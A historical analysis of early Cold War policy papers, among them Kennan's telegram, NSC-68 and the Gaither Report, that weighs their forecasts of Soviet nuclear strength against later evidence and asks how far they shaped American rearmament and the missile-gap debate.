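On 24 September 1946 Truman's counsel Clark Clifford and his aide George Elsey gave the president a top-secret report, "American Relations With the Soviet Union" (listed in the Truman Library's *Clifford, Clark M. Papers*). They accused Moscow of regularly breaking agreements and of wanting Communist governments in as many countries as possible, and they called for more nuclear weapons and more troops (summarised in Nuremberg Media's *Harry Truman Receives Clifford Elsey Report*, 2021). Truman kept the report to himself because he feared an outcry if it got out, according to the history blog Literary and Historical Considerations. It therefore had little chance to change other officials' minds, but they continued in the same direction over the next six months, which makes it less likely that the policy depended on any single document. Clifford and Elsey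 had also drawn on Kennan's analysis, and had reached a military conclusion from it ten months before the "X" article appeared.

Lawrence explains in *After WWII* that Soviet intelligence obtained Kennan's telegram, and the leadership ordered its ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, to write a comparable one. Novikov's cable of 27 September, translated in *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, describes an American drive to dominate the world. In an excerpt in Encyclopedia.com's *Novikov, Nikolai V.*, he warned that the United States was preparing for war with the Soviet Union. Lawrence thinks it unclear whether Novikov believed this or wrote what his superiors wanted to read. Kennan is less likely to have written to please his superiors, since he had argued for firmness when Washington did not want to hear it.

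Kennan and Novikov nevertheless reasoned in similar ways. Each attributed the other country's hostility to its internal system and hardly at all to his own government's conduct. *Origins of the Cold War* (Jensen, 1993) prints the two cables beside one by the British diplomat Frank Roberts, who reached conclusions like Kennan's. Roberts had read Kennan's telegram, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

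### Which of the claims were right?

| Kind of claim | What Kennan claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The Soviet Union was much weaker than the West | Right in 1946, although its army was very strong near its own borders |
| Forecast, undated | Moscow would press Iran, Turkey and possibly Bornholm | Right about Turkey and Iran, where its troops already were; they left Bornholm that April |
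| Forecast, undated | Stalin's death might shake Soviet power to its foundations | The system survived his death in 1953 |
| Intention | Moscow sought to weaken the West but would avoid needless risks | Mostly consistent with its conduct, but hard to prove |
| Consequence | If the United States did not offer other nations guidance, Moscow would | Untested, because the Marshall Plan followed |
| Remedy | Firmness would make Moscow retreat without a general war | Mostly right: it left Iran and lifted its blockade of Berlin, but backed the invasion of South Korea |

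Even the Iranian success is less clear than it looks, because Moscow also left with a promise of a share in Iran's oil. (The Iranian parliament rejected the deal in 1947.)

Kennan made his most famous forecast in the "X" article. He supposed that the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, and argued that the strain would encourage tendencies that "must eventually find their outlet in either the breakup or the gradual mellowing" of that power. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The Atlantic Council's *The Long Telegram just turned 80. Our times demand a new one* (2026) concludes that he was right about the "seeds of its own decay", provided that the democracies remained steady.

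This deserves less credit as a forecast of timing. Kennan was wrong by about three decades if he meant ten to fifteen years as a prediction, and he gave no date if he meant it only as a supposition. "Breakup" and "mellowing" cover a wide range of outcomes, and he thought in 1947 that the decay was probably "well advanced". He did much better on how the end might come. He wrote that if anything disrupted the unity of the Communist Party, Russia might change "overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest" of societies, which is close to what happened.

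The Soviet collapse supports Kennan's account of the country's weaknesses better than it supports his policy of containment. He had pointed to a tired population, a lopsided economy and the lack of an orderly way to replace leaders, all of which would have existed without containment. Western pressure may have made these problems worse, as he expected, but there is no way to test this.

### Did readers misunderstand containment?

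In the "X" article Kennan called for "counter-force" at "constantly shifting geographical and political points", and later for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached. The columnist Walter Lippmann objected in the autumn of 1947 that this would tie down American forces around the edges of the Soviet Union indefinitely and leave the initiative to Moscow. Kennan did not answer him publicly until his 1967 memoirs, where he wrote that he had meant "the political containment of a political threat" and admitted that his language had been "careless and indiscriminate".

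American Foreign Relations' *Containment: Reflections on Kennan's Original Meaning* suggests that by 1967 Kennan had moved closer to Lippmann than his 1947 text justified. Wright went through Kennan's lectures and papers from 1944 to 1947 and found much to support a military reading of containment. In September 1946 Kennan had spoken of containing the Russians "both militarily and politically". In January 1947 he asked for a mobile task force to fight limited wars. That April he told an Air War College audience that about ten atomic bombs could cripple Russia's ability to make war, and that in some circumstances the United States might have to consider striking first.

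But Wright also quotes Kennan listing psychological, economic, political and diplomatic weapons, which he thought sufficient as long as the United States kept "a preponderance of strength". In May 1947 Kennan called the contest a "political war" in which military power was only one part of the formula. The "X" article warns against threats and blustering. He seems to have wanted the United States to keep strong forces in the background but rely mainly on politics and economic aid. This gave the military a larger role than he later admitted, but a smaller one than fighting wherever the Russians advanced would have.

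Readers of the "X" article could not have worked this out, because Kennan never explained in it what "counter-force" meant or which places mattered most. Officials who wanted larger armed forces could quote it as easily as those who wanted economic aid. Kennan lost influence in the State Department as colleagues took up the military version of containment, which Paul Nitze's group set out in NSC-68 in 1950.

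## Did NSC-68 cause the American rearmament of 1950, and were its numbers right?

In January 1950 Paul Nitze replaced Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. By April his group had given President Truman NSC-68, a top-secret paper of almost seventy pages calling for a rapid military build-up. By the end of the year Truman had approved a defence budget more than three times the one he had planned that spring. Most of the increase was due to the Korean War, because Truman was still trying to cut defence spending when it began. Nitze's group probably had more influence on what the money was for than on the amount. They were nearly right about how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would have, but they were guessing when they assumed that about half would hit their targets.

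### How Nitze's group wrote it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years sooner than American officials had expected, and the Communists took power in China that October. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved work on a hydrogen bomb and told his Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine American objectives in light of Soviet nuclear weapons.

Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had promised Truman to hold military spending to about $13 billion a year, but Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, wanted larger conventional forces. Ojserkis's doctoral thesis, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, describes how Acheson used the review to build a coalition against Johnson's ceiling. Acheson met Nitze daily during the drafting, while Johnson handed his department's share to a retired general and stopped following it.

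The military members first offered a fairly optimistic draft, which the State Department members rejected. Major General Truman Landon, who led the military team, at first refused to consider requesting more than $5 billion extra a year. In a 1993 lecture printed in Nitze and Drew (1994), *NSC-68*, Nitze recalled that anything above that sum had been "beyond their imaginations". Landon changed his mind after long discussions with Nitze and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This is the best evidence that the project changed anyone's mind before the war, though Ojserkis thinks the Chiefs may have meant to use the review against Johnson all along.

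Nitze told his writers to "hit it hard". On 16 March Robert Lovett, a former Under Secretary of State whom the group consulted, recommended "Hemingway sentences". The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* quotes his reasoning that people who could "sell every useless article known to man in large quantities" should be able to sell their own "very fine story". Acheson wrote in his memoirs that NSC-68's purpose was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and get it carried out. He thought an official seeking support for a major policy could not write like a doctoral student: "Qualification must give way to simplicity of statement, nicety and nuance to bluntness".

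Nitze disagreed in 1993, saying that the drafters had only wanted to give the president a thorough assessment. But forty years earlier, at a seminar with Acheson, he had said that the aim was to start a political campaign for more defence money. The earlier account is more believable, partly because it explains why the paper contains no budget. According to Cornell University Press' *NSC-68*, a chapter from a biography of Nitze, he believed the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security. He left the figure out because with it "we never would have gotten the concurrences" from other officials. (In 1993 he put his estimate at $40 billion for the military alone, and said that Acheson had wanted to settle the policy before discussing its cost.)

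Nitze and Acheson also controlled who saw the drafts. Nitze used security rules to keep them from the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget. Kennan, who was still in the department, argued in February for "drastic measures to reduce the exorbitant cost of defense". Ojserkis writes that Acheson sent Kennan on a fact-finding trip to Latin America to get him out of the way. On 22 March Nitze and Acheson presented the draft to Johnson, who had seen no more than a two-page summary. He shouted that they had gone behind his back, and walked out after about fourteen minutes. By then much of his own department supported the paper, and on 11 April he signed it too. According to Nitze, Johnson signed because he "knew when he was beaten".

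### Four courses of action

The National Security Council's *NSC 68* gave Truman four choices. He could continue current policies, withdraw into isolation, go to war, or build up the political, economic and military strength of the "free world" more rapidly.

NSC-68 argued that continuing current policies would end in isolation. The West was getting weaker relative to the Soviet Union, so America's allies would lose confidence and drift towards neutrality, and the United States would withdraw from one position after another until it held only the Western Hemisphere. Isolation would let Moscow dominate Europe and Asia and leave Americans to surrender or fight alone. An atomic attack on the Soviet Union would not make it capitulate or stop its armies from overrunning Europe, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That left the build-up, which NSC-68 called "the only course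 which is consistent with progress" towards the nation's purpose.

Few readers in the government wanted isolation or a surprise attack, so the real choice was between current programmes and a large increase. NSC-68 included no option in between, such as the extra $5 billion that Landon first had in mind. Because it gave no costs, readers could not compare a moderate increase with a large one.

While NSC-68 was still a draft, Llewellyn Thompson told Acheson in his *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* that its conclusions did "not appear to flow logically" from the analysis. The drafters wanted sharp increases in military spending and aid but had not examined existing programmes or shown how far they fell short. Thompson suspected that the government mainly needed to allocate its money better, and proposed a high-level board to examine the question. If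 Nitze's group had developed that idea, Truman would have had a serious fifth option.

The drafters discussed another obvious alternative, negotiation, at length but insisted that it was "not a possible separate course of action". Ojserkis thinks they did this so that Truman would not see a choice between negotiating and arming. They proposed terms that, by their own account, Moscow could not accept without changing its whole system. A Soviet refusal would help win public support for the build-up. If Moscow unexpectedly agreed to effective arms control but changed nothing else, Washington would "have to consider very carefully" whether to accept.

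The physicist Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, questioned this at a meeting on 10 March. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), Smyth saw no harm in trying to negotiate and thought even failed talks would clarify matters for the public. Nitze replied that talks would succeed only if the United States could "lead from strength". He also worried that Moscow might offer a superficially attractive deal, and that rejecting it would divide Americans.

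### The calculation behind 1954

NSC-68 used the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates of the number of Soviet bombs, which the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission had accepted. It admitted that nobody knew the true numbers. The table compares these estimates, from the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68* (1950), with annual figures that the nuclear researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen reconstructed after the Cold War.

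| Year | Soviet bombs by mid-year, according to NSC-68 | Later reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | about 5 |
| 1951 | 25–40 | about 25 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | about 50 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | about 120 |
| 1954 | 200 | about 150 |

The drafters had no proper assessment of Soviet accuracy, so they adopted a "planning estimate" that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs sent would reach their targets. At the midpoint, 200 bombs would mean 100 delivered, enough to "seriously damage this country". The drafters expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs by mid-1954, so they made 1954 the critical date.

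The stockpile forecast has held up well, considering that the first Soviet test had just surprised the agencies that made it. If Norris and Kristensen are right, the agencies' estimate was too high for 1950 but close for the next three years, and the Soviet Union reached 200 bombs in about 1955, about a year later than forecast.

The forecast looked more precise than it was. For mid-1953, the highest estimate of the number of bombs was nearly twice the lowest. Combined with the range for the share that would be delivered, that meant 28 to 81 bombs on target. For 1954, the year that mattered most to the argument, the forecast gave only a single figure of 200 bombs. Even if that figure were exact, the delivery range would give between 80 and 120 hits.

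The claim about delivery was much weaker. NSC-68 stated that the Soviet Union already had more than enough aircraft to carry all its bombs. It did have a suitable bomber, the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, but the Tu-4 could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. Bombers designed for the round trip did not enter Soviet service until the mid-1950s. One-way attacks were possible, and a cautious planner had to consider them, but the paper's argument depended on Moscow sending its entire stockpile this way and on half of the bombs arriving.

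It also required Moscow to aim every bomb at the United States. Yet the drafters expected the same stockpile to lay waste to the British Isles and destroy the vital centres of Western Europe, as a longer extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) shows. If half of the 200 bombs had gone to Europe, about 50 would have hit North America at the same rate of delivery. That would still have been a catastrophe, but the drafters had defined the critical date by 100 bombs hitting their targets. They stated two of their assumptions openly: the attack would be a surprise, and American defences would be no better than the government already planned.

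Some of the other numbers were less reliable. Nitze admitted in 1993 that the agencies had significantly overstated the strength of the Soviet army, which the CIA credited with about 175 combat-capable divisions. A third of them turned out to be at full strength, a third at half strength, and a third little more than skeletons. Excluding the skeleton divisions, that is equivalent to about 88 full-strength divisions. Ojserkis still thinks the Soviet Union had real superiority in conventional forces in Europe, even if the administration may have overstated it.

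The economic figures in NSC-68 could have supported a calmer paper. The document put Soviet military spending at $9 billion, or 14 per cent of an economy worth about $65 billion, and American military spending at $15 billion, or 6 per cent of $255 billion. It argued that Moscow got considerably more fighting power for each dollar because Soviet soldiers and civilians lived so poorly. This was a reasonable point, but the comparison did not estimate how much more, so readers could not tell from it whether the difference was enough to offset American spending that was two-thirds higher.

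NSC-68 warned that a "disastrous situation" might arise in 1954 if American programmes did not change. Many people later thought Nitze had expected war that year, but he called this a misconception, and the text supports him. Since the programmes did change, the fact that 1954 passed peacefully does not refute the warning.

Officials soon stopped using the date. After Chinese troops drove back American and allied forces in Korea in November 1950, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs decided to complete the build-up two years sooner. Butler, one of Nitze's deputies, told a December meeting that the period of greatest danger was already directly ahead (*Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, 1950). Two years later, Nitze and a colleague warned that an attack with 500 or more bombs would destroy the United States' ability to recover, and that the Soviet Union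 could launch one "in a few years". They did not say where the estimate came from.

### Was the Soviet Union bent on world domination?

NSC-68 claimed that Moscow had a "design for world domination" and contrasted the American free society with the Soviet "slave state". At a meeting on the draft in February, recorded in the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer asked whether the drafters were so sure the comparison was "between jet black and pure white". Nitze said he did not think they had given that impression. On 10 March he conceded that the draft tended to overestimate Russian strength and underestimate Russian weaknesses, and said his staff were rewriting the chapter.

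Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading Soviet specialists, had a more basic objection. He thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about controlling their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Nitze adopted this order in the final text, and NSC-68 says that Soviet leaders wanted to secure their power first at home and then in the countries they already controlled. But in the next sentence NSC-68 says that this "requires the dynamic extension of their authority", which made expansion a condition of survival instead of a lower priority. Nitze said he was never able to satisfy Bohlen or Kennan.

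Bohlen saw a case for some rearmament. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a memorandum for a later review of NSC-68, he argued that the case for arming rested on features of the Soviet system that no analyst disputed, including its dictatorship and its constant efforts to increase its military strength. This argument was safer because it did not depend on knowing what Stalin wanted.

The North Korean invasion of South Korea on 25 June 1950 is poor evidence of a Soviet plan for world domination. Teaching American History's *NSC 68 United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* notes that Moscow had not ordered it. Stalin allowed an ally to attack a weakly defended neighbour, which an opportunist would be at least as likely to do as a man following a plan. To many readers, though, the invasion seemed to prove Nitze right, and Air & Space Forces Magazine still says that it vindicated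 him.

Nitze deserves more credit for a less famous forecast, which he made in a study dated 8 February 1950. He wrote that Moscow was becoming more willing to take risks, including by using force in local areas, and that this raised the chance of war through miscalculation. He expected Moscow to test American resolve in places such as Indochina, Berlin and the Korean peninsula. NSC-68 also warned that the United States had no forces ready to meet a local attack locally, and both the forecast and the warning proved right within months.

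The National Security Council's *NSC 68* is also more cautious in places than its rhetoric suggests. Its conclusions repeat a judgment from 1948 that Soviet leaders "probably do not intend deliberate armed action" against the United States at that time. Heuser (1991), in *NSC 68 and the Soviet Threat*, rejects the view that the paper was a vast overreaction, citing what Western intelligence reported in 1950. That is a good defence of the figures, which the drafters did not invent, but a weaker one of the language, because Bohlen and Oppenheimer objected to the drafts at the time. Asked in 1975 about the contrast between freedom and slavery, Nitze said that he would now write it somewhat differently, but that it had been "really a passionate belief".

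### Would the build-up work, and could the country afford it?

NSC-68 proposed making the United States and its allies strong enough that the Kremlin would first relax its pressure, then gradually withdraw, and finally change its system. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but it may never have intended to. It did not withdraw from most of Eastern Europe for four decades. In the short run it responded with its own military build-up, which Ojserkis says began in 1950 and 1951.

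Nitze could reply that the government never really tried his remedy. Near the end of Truman's presidency, he was still unhappy with American conventional forces and complained in a memorandum that security programmes had "never actually been consistent with our objectives". But if tripling the budget was not a fair test, it is hard to say what would have been, because NSC-68 does not specify how many divisions or dollars would be enough.

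NSC-68 suggested that the build-up might not lower living standards, noting that American consumers had spent about a fifth more in 1944 than in 1939, despite the war. Ojserkis objects that the economy had enormous unused capacity in 1940, after a decade of depression, and so could produce weapons without taking much from consumers. Nitze probably had doubts himself, because he had told the National Security Council in October 1949 that civilian living standards might have to fall. The administration later brought back price and wage controls and borrowed heavily. Nitze, who had wanted higher taxes, blamed the borrowing for the persistent inflation that followed.

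The Budget Bureau gave its views once NSC-68 had reached the White House. On 8 May William Schaub, one of its senior officials, complained that the paper did not explain what the country was committed to defend or how it would pay. He thought its most serious error was to underplay economic and social change. People in poor and newly independent countries cared about their own problems, and Schaub argued that the United States could not win the Cold War by relying mainly on military force, even if it also gave large amounts of aid. Kennan likewise preferred economic and diplomatic measures, concentrated on a few vital regions. NSC-68 did include economic aid and political measures in its eleven-point programme, but it called for only "some increase" in aid, against a "substantial increase" in military spending.

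### From April to December 1950

The dates are the best evidence on whether NSC-68 caused the rearmament.

| Date in 1950 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Truman receives NSC-68 |
| 12 April | He asks the National Security Council for specific programmes and their cost |
| 4 May | He tells reporters that the next defence budget will be smaller |
| 25 June | North Korea invades South Korea |
| Summer | He asks Congress for about $10 billion more for defence |
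| 30 September | He approves the conclusions of NSC-68 |
| November | Chinese troops drive back American and allied forces in Korea |
| 14–16 December | He approves a four-year programme and declares a national emergency |

Ojserkis says Truman signed the paper on 11 April, while most accounts date his approval to September. The disagreement hardly matters, because an April signature would not have committed him to any particular spending, and he went on cutting. On 20 April he told Johnson that the services could probably find half a billion dollars' worth of equipment they already had, some of it rusting. In May he encouraged the director of the Budget Bureau to keep raising questions about NSC-68, and said the programme was not as large "as some of the people seemed to think". On 22 June, three days before the invasion, he told reporters that the country could not afford the 70-group air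 force that some members of Congress wanted. By then Nitze had left Washington for a holiday, frustrated by his lack of progress.

Truman received NSC-68 and ordered work on it, but he resisted its main recommendation for eleven weeks. Before the Korean War, he planned to spend about $13.5 billion on defence in fiscal year 1951. Nitze and Drew give the final budget as $48.2 billion, while the Council on Foreign Relations puts actual spending at $58 billion. The lower figure is closer to what Truman requested. His original plan, the $10 billion he added in the summer and the $16.8 billion he added in December total about $40 billion, before military aid to allies.

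Much of the change also came before Truman approved NSC-68. Ojserkis argues that the critical decisions were made between 25 June and 19 September, and that Truman was the decisive influence. Truman twice asked for more money soon after a military shock, and the largest request, in December, followed the Chinese attack.

### What the paper added

Many historians have given NSC-68 a leading part in the rearmament. Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, observes that accounts of the build-up nearly always focus on it. Ojserkis describes a body of work in which officials at State and Defense effectively adopted the policy in the spring of 1950, before the Korean War. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, still writes that the document "fundamentally reoriented American grand strategy for a generation". But Acheson said "Korea saved us",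 although he had more reason than most to credit the paper.

In July 1951, when he was asking Congress for money, Truman said that military spending would have increased without the Korean War, though by less. In January 1953, when he no longer needed money from Congress, he told a journalist that if Stalin had not allowed the invasion, the United States would have "completely disarmed" as it had after the First World War. Ojserkis finds the second statement closer to the truth. It is surely exaggerated, since the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China had alarmed many officials besides Nitze. Without the war, pressure from the State Department and the Chiefs might have won a few billion dollars more, perhaps the $5 billion that Landon had once thought was the most he could ask for, but it seems very unlikely that it would have won $35 billion.

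The better argument for NSC-68's influence is that Truman rearmed to defend Europe as well as to fight in Korea. The war alone would have required only a temporary army, but he also sent four divisions to Germany, gave the North Atlantic alliance a command structure, and increased aid to its members. According to Ojserkis, he rearmed mainly because the invasion of South Korea changed his view of what Moscow might do in Europe. NSC-68 had made a similar argument in April, describing Western Europe as exposed and recommending conventional forces and military aid to defend it.

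But officials could have drawn that conclusion without NSC-68. The invasion reminded almost everyone in the administration of Germany's attack on Poland in 1939. In August 1949, Nitze had worked with a British and American team that estimated it would cost $45 billion to equip a force to hold the Rhine. So the plan for defending Europe on the ground was circulating before NSC-68, and the memory of 1939 would have made officials receptive to it.

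Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000) takes a middle position, acknowledging that Truman had neither formally approved nor carried out NSC-68 when the war began, but crediting the paper with preparing the way for the rearmament that followed. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. NSC-68 had put the leading people at State and Defense, including Johnson, on record in favour of a build-up. It had also led Truman to order a committee to work out the details, and that committee had already started when the invasion came.

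When Truman needed a budget in the summer of 1950, NSC-68 gave him reasons for a large one but could not supply the numbers. In its *Comments on NSC/68 Programs*, the National Security Resources Board called the programmes' costs a "first approximation" and noted that several departments had not yet sent their estimates. The committee did not finish a full set of programmes and costs until 21 September, almost three months into the war, and Truman sent those back for revision.

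## What did the Gaither Report get wrong about Soviet missiles?

The Gaither Report, written by a panel of outside experts, reached President Eisenhower in November 1957, five weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It warned that the Soviets would probably have a significant force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1959, but at the end of 1960 they had two. Eisenhower turned down most of the proposed programme, but news of the secret report leaked, and the supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 election. The report's warning that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their open bases was much better founded.

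### From fallout shelters to bomber bases

In April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies of how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. It assigned one to a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the board of RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, helped write the report. Gaither fell ill in September, and Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, took over.

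By then the panel was looking well beyond shelters. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986), Sprague recalled that the head of another study had briefed Gaither and urged him to widen the assignment, arguing that civilians would be safest if the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, was well protected, because then probably nobody would attack. The panel agreed.

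The Gaither Report, printed in the congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), divides the future into four periods. Until 1959 or early 1960, either side's bombers might almost completely disarm the other in a surprise attack. For the next two years or so, the Soviet Union would probably have ICBMs with megaton warheads, while the United States would probably have no ICBMs and no warning of a missile attack, so the Strategic Air Command "could be completely vulnerable". From 1961 or 1962, better warning and protected bases would help, but by the 1970s the two sides might reach an "extremely unstable equilibrium". The report called the two years after it was written critical, and the risk of not acting at once "unacceptable".

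The main text never estimates how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, and its forecasts vary in certainty. In the body of the report, the Soviet Union "may" be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, but in the timetable it "will probably" have a significant capability by then.

Unlike NSC-68, the Gaither Report gave the president a cost estimate from the start. It called for $44.22 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. The first $19.09 billion would put SAC on alert, disperse and shelter its aircraft, and raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The other $25.13 billion would pay for fallout shelters, better air defences and a defence against missiles. Spending would peak in 1961, at almost a third above the existing budget.

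### Why Eisenhower declined most of it

Eisenhower heard the panel on 7 November, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records his and his advisers' reactions. He thanked the members warmly but asked how much of the national product Americans would agree to spend, and whether the programme would mean bringing back the economic controls he had abolished on taking office. He thought Soviet leaders would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on their people, but that he could not.

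Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected to the shelters. If Americans had them and Europeans did not, he argued, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies". He also pointed out that Moscow had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was militarily stronger than it had ever been in peacetime, so more weapons would not necessarily have prevented those gains. But he strongly agreed that the country had to keep a force able to deter an attack.

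After the meeting, Sprague told a smaller group in the president's office how few SAC bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. He said SAC had improved since then but still urgently needed to correct the weakness.

The Council asked the departments to comment and in January 1958 ordered more reports on air defence, the retaliatory forces and shelters. The Joint Committee on Defense Production found no immediate effect on strategic programmes or civil defence, apart from a slight rise in defence spending.

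Eisenhower had information that most later readers of the panel's report lacked. American U-2 aircraft had been secretly photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign of a large ICBM force. This gave him reason to doubt that such a force existed, but did not rule it out. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that the flights were sporadic and could not cover the whole country, so Air Force analysts could always argue that the missiles were in areas nobody had photographed.

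The Sputnik satellite also surprised Eisenhower less than it did the public. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) describes how he had received intelligence on Soviet plans for several years, and how newspapers were reporting congressmen's complaints about cuts in missile spending within two days of the launch. Sputnik was therefore a less powerful focusing event for Eisenhower than for Congress and the press.

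### How a secret report became a campaign issue

At the end of the November meeting, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long its business could be kept secret. On 21 November William Foster, the panel's co-director, spoke to business leaders at a confidential session, later published as the Committee for Economic Development's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (1958). Time's *Civil Defense* described news of a "mysterious report" spreading through Washington. On 20 December, about six weeks after the meeting, Chalmers Roberts summarised the Gaither Report on the front page of *The Washington Post*, under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

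The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, called some published claims "completely contrary to the report". But the administration would not release the text, so outsiders could not check whether Hagerty or the journalists had described it correctly. It stayed classified until January 1973, when The New York Times won its release from a review committee chaired by Eisenhower's son John.

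By January 1959 the idea was called the "missile gap". *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips, 1959), a magazine article by a retired brigadier general, asked whether Moscow would soon be able to attack without fear of retaliation. Senator John F. Kennedy took up the charge, and the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him blaming "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for a race the country was losing. In October 1960, as the Democratic candidate, he told a television audience that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

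Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July. But Day adds that the intelligence agencies still disagreed, so Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force. Once in office, he found that the missile gap did not exist. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told him in a taped conversation that it was a "myth" that had done great harm.

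The leaked report was only one source of the myth. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, concludes that official estimates contributed to the crisis, but that it was caused by Soviet progress with missiles and satellites in 1957 and by public comparisons of the two countries' programmes. The Gaither Report probably also contributed to the crisis without causing it. Senators were already taking testimony on Soviet missiles in November 1957, before the *Post* published its story, and Kennedy could have campaigned on Sputnik alone. The panel gave Eisenhower's critics authority, because he had commissioned it and its advisers included Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense.

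The report had little influence on the president who received it and more on legislators, journalists and the next administration. Kennedy got more money for strategic weapons, including many that the panel had recommended, but could not get large sums for fallout shelters, the panel's original subject.

### What the estimates counted

American intelligence agencies revised their view of the Soviet force repeatedly between 1957 and 1961. The figures below all refer to 1961.

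| When estimated | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | What the figure meant |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | What Moscow could deploy if it tried |
| August 1958 | Up to 500 | The same |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | The probable force |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army, Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | The probable force |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Current strength |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Current strength, after satellite photography |
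| Later evidence | About 4 | Actual deployment |

Day gives the actual number as four. RussianSpaceWeb counts four launch pads at Plesetsk, the one operational base, and two more at the test range. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States always had at least as many ICBMs deployed as the Soviet Union during these years.

The first two estimates described production capacity. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles and judged that Moscow could reach that number two or at most three years after fielding its first ten. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) repeated the figure, with a footnote warning that the numbers measure capacity and "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".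 It also admitted that analysts had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

The footnote disappeared from public debate. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, people compared estimates of future Soviet strength with the force the United States planned to build. Those estimates were of the most the Soviet Union could build, and almost any industrial rival would have appeared to be ahead in such a comparison.

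In January 1960 Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the estimates would now show what the Soviet Union probably would do, instead of what it could do. But the new figure for mid-1961, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was still at least 35 times too high. Analysts had calculated how many missiles Moscow would need to hit SAC's bases, and noted that American missiles would become much harder to destroy after 1961. They rejected the idea of a crash programme but assumed that Soviet planners would want a large force early. In effect, they now assumed that Moscow would build what seemed sensible from Washington, rather than everything it could.

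The intelligence agencies also gave too little weight to what they had failed to find. In August 1960, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reported that they could not positively identify any operational launch sites or training of ICBM troops. Most agencies treated this as a gap in the evidence. The Army's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that the negative evidence mattered and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

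A simple calculation supports him. Suppose photographs had covered only a quarter of the likely areas, and Moscow had built ten sites at random across all those areas. The chance of missing all ten would have been 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. The real chance was higher because analysts did not yet know what a site looked like, but every search that found nothing should still have lowered the estimate.

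According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had expected 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, by far the most accurate estimate. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate served their interests and a high one served the Air Force's. The Arms Control Association considers it hard to establish whether such interests shaped the Air Force's numbers.

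### What the satellites showed

As late as June 1961, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that it relied on indirect evidence, such as Soviet military thinking, much more for its missile estimates than for its bomber estimates. The first successful Corona spy satellite had flown in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They found only a few sites and cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50.

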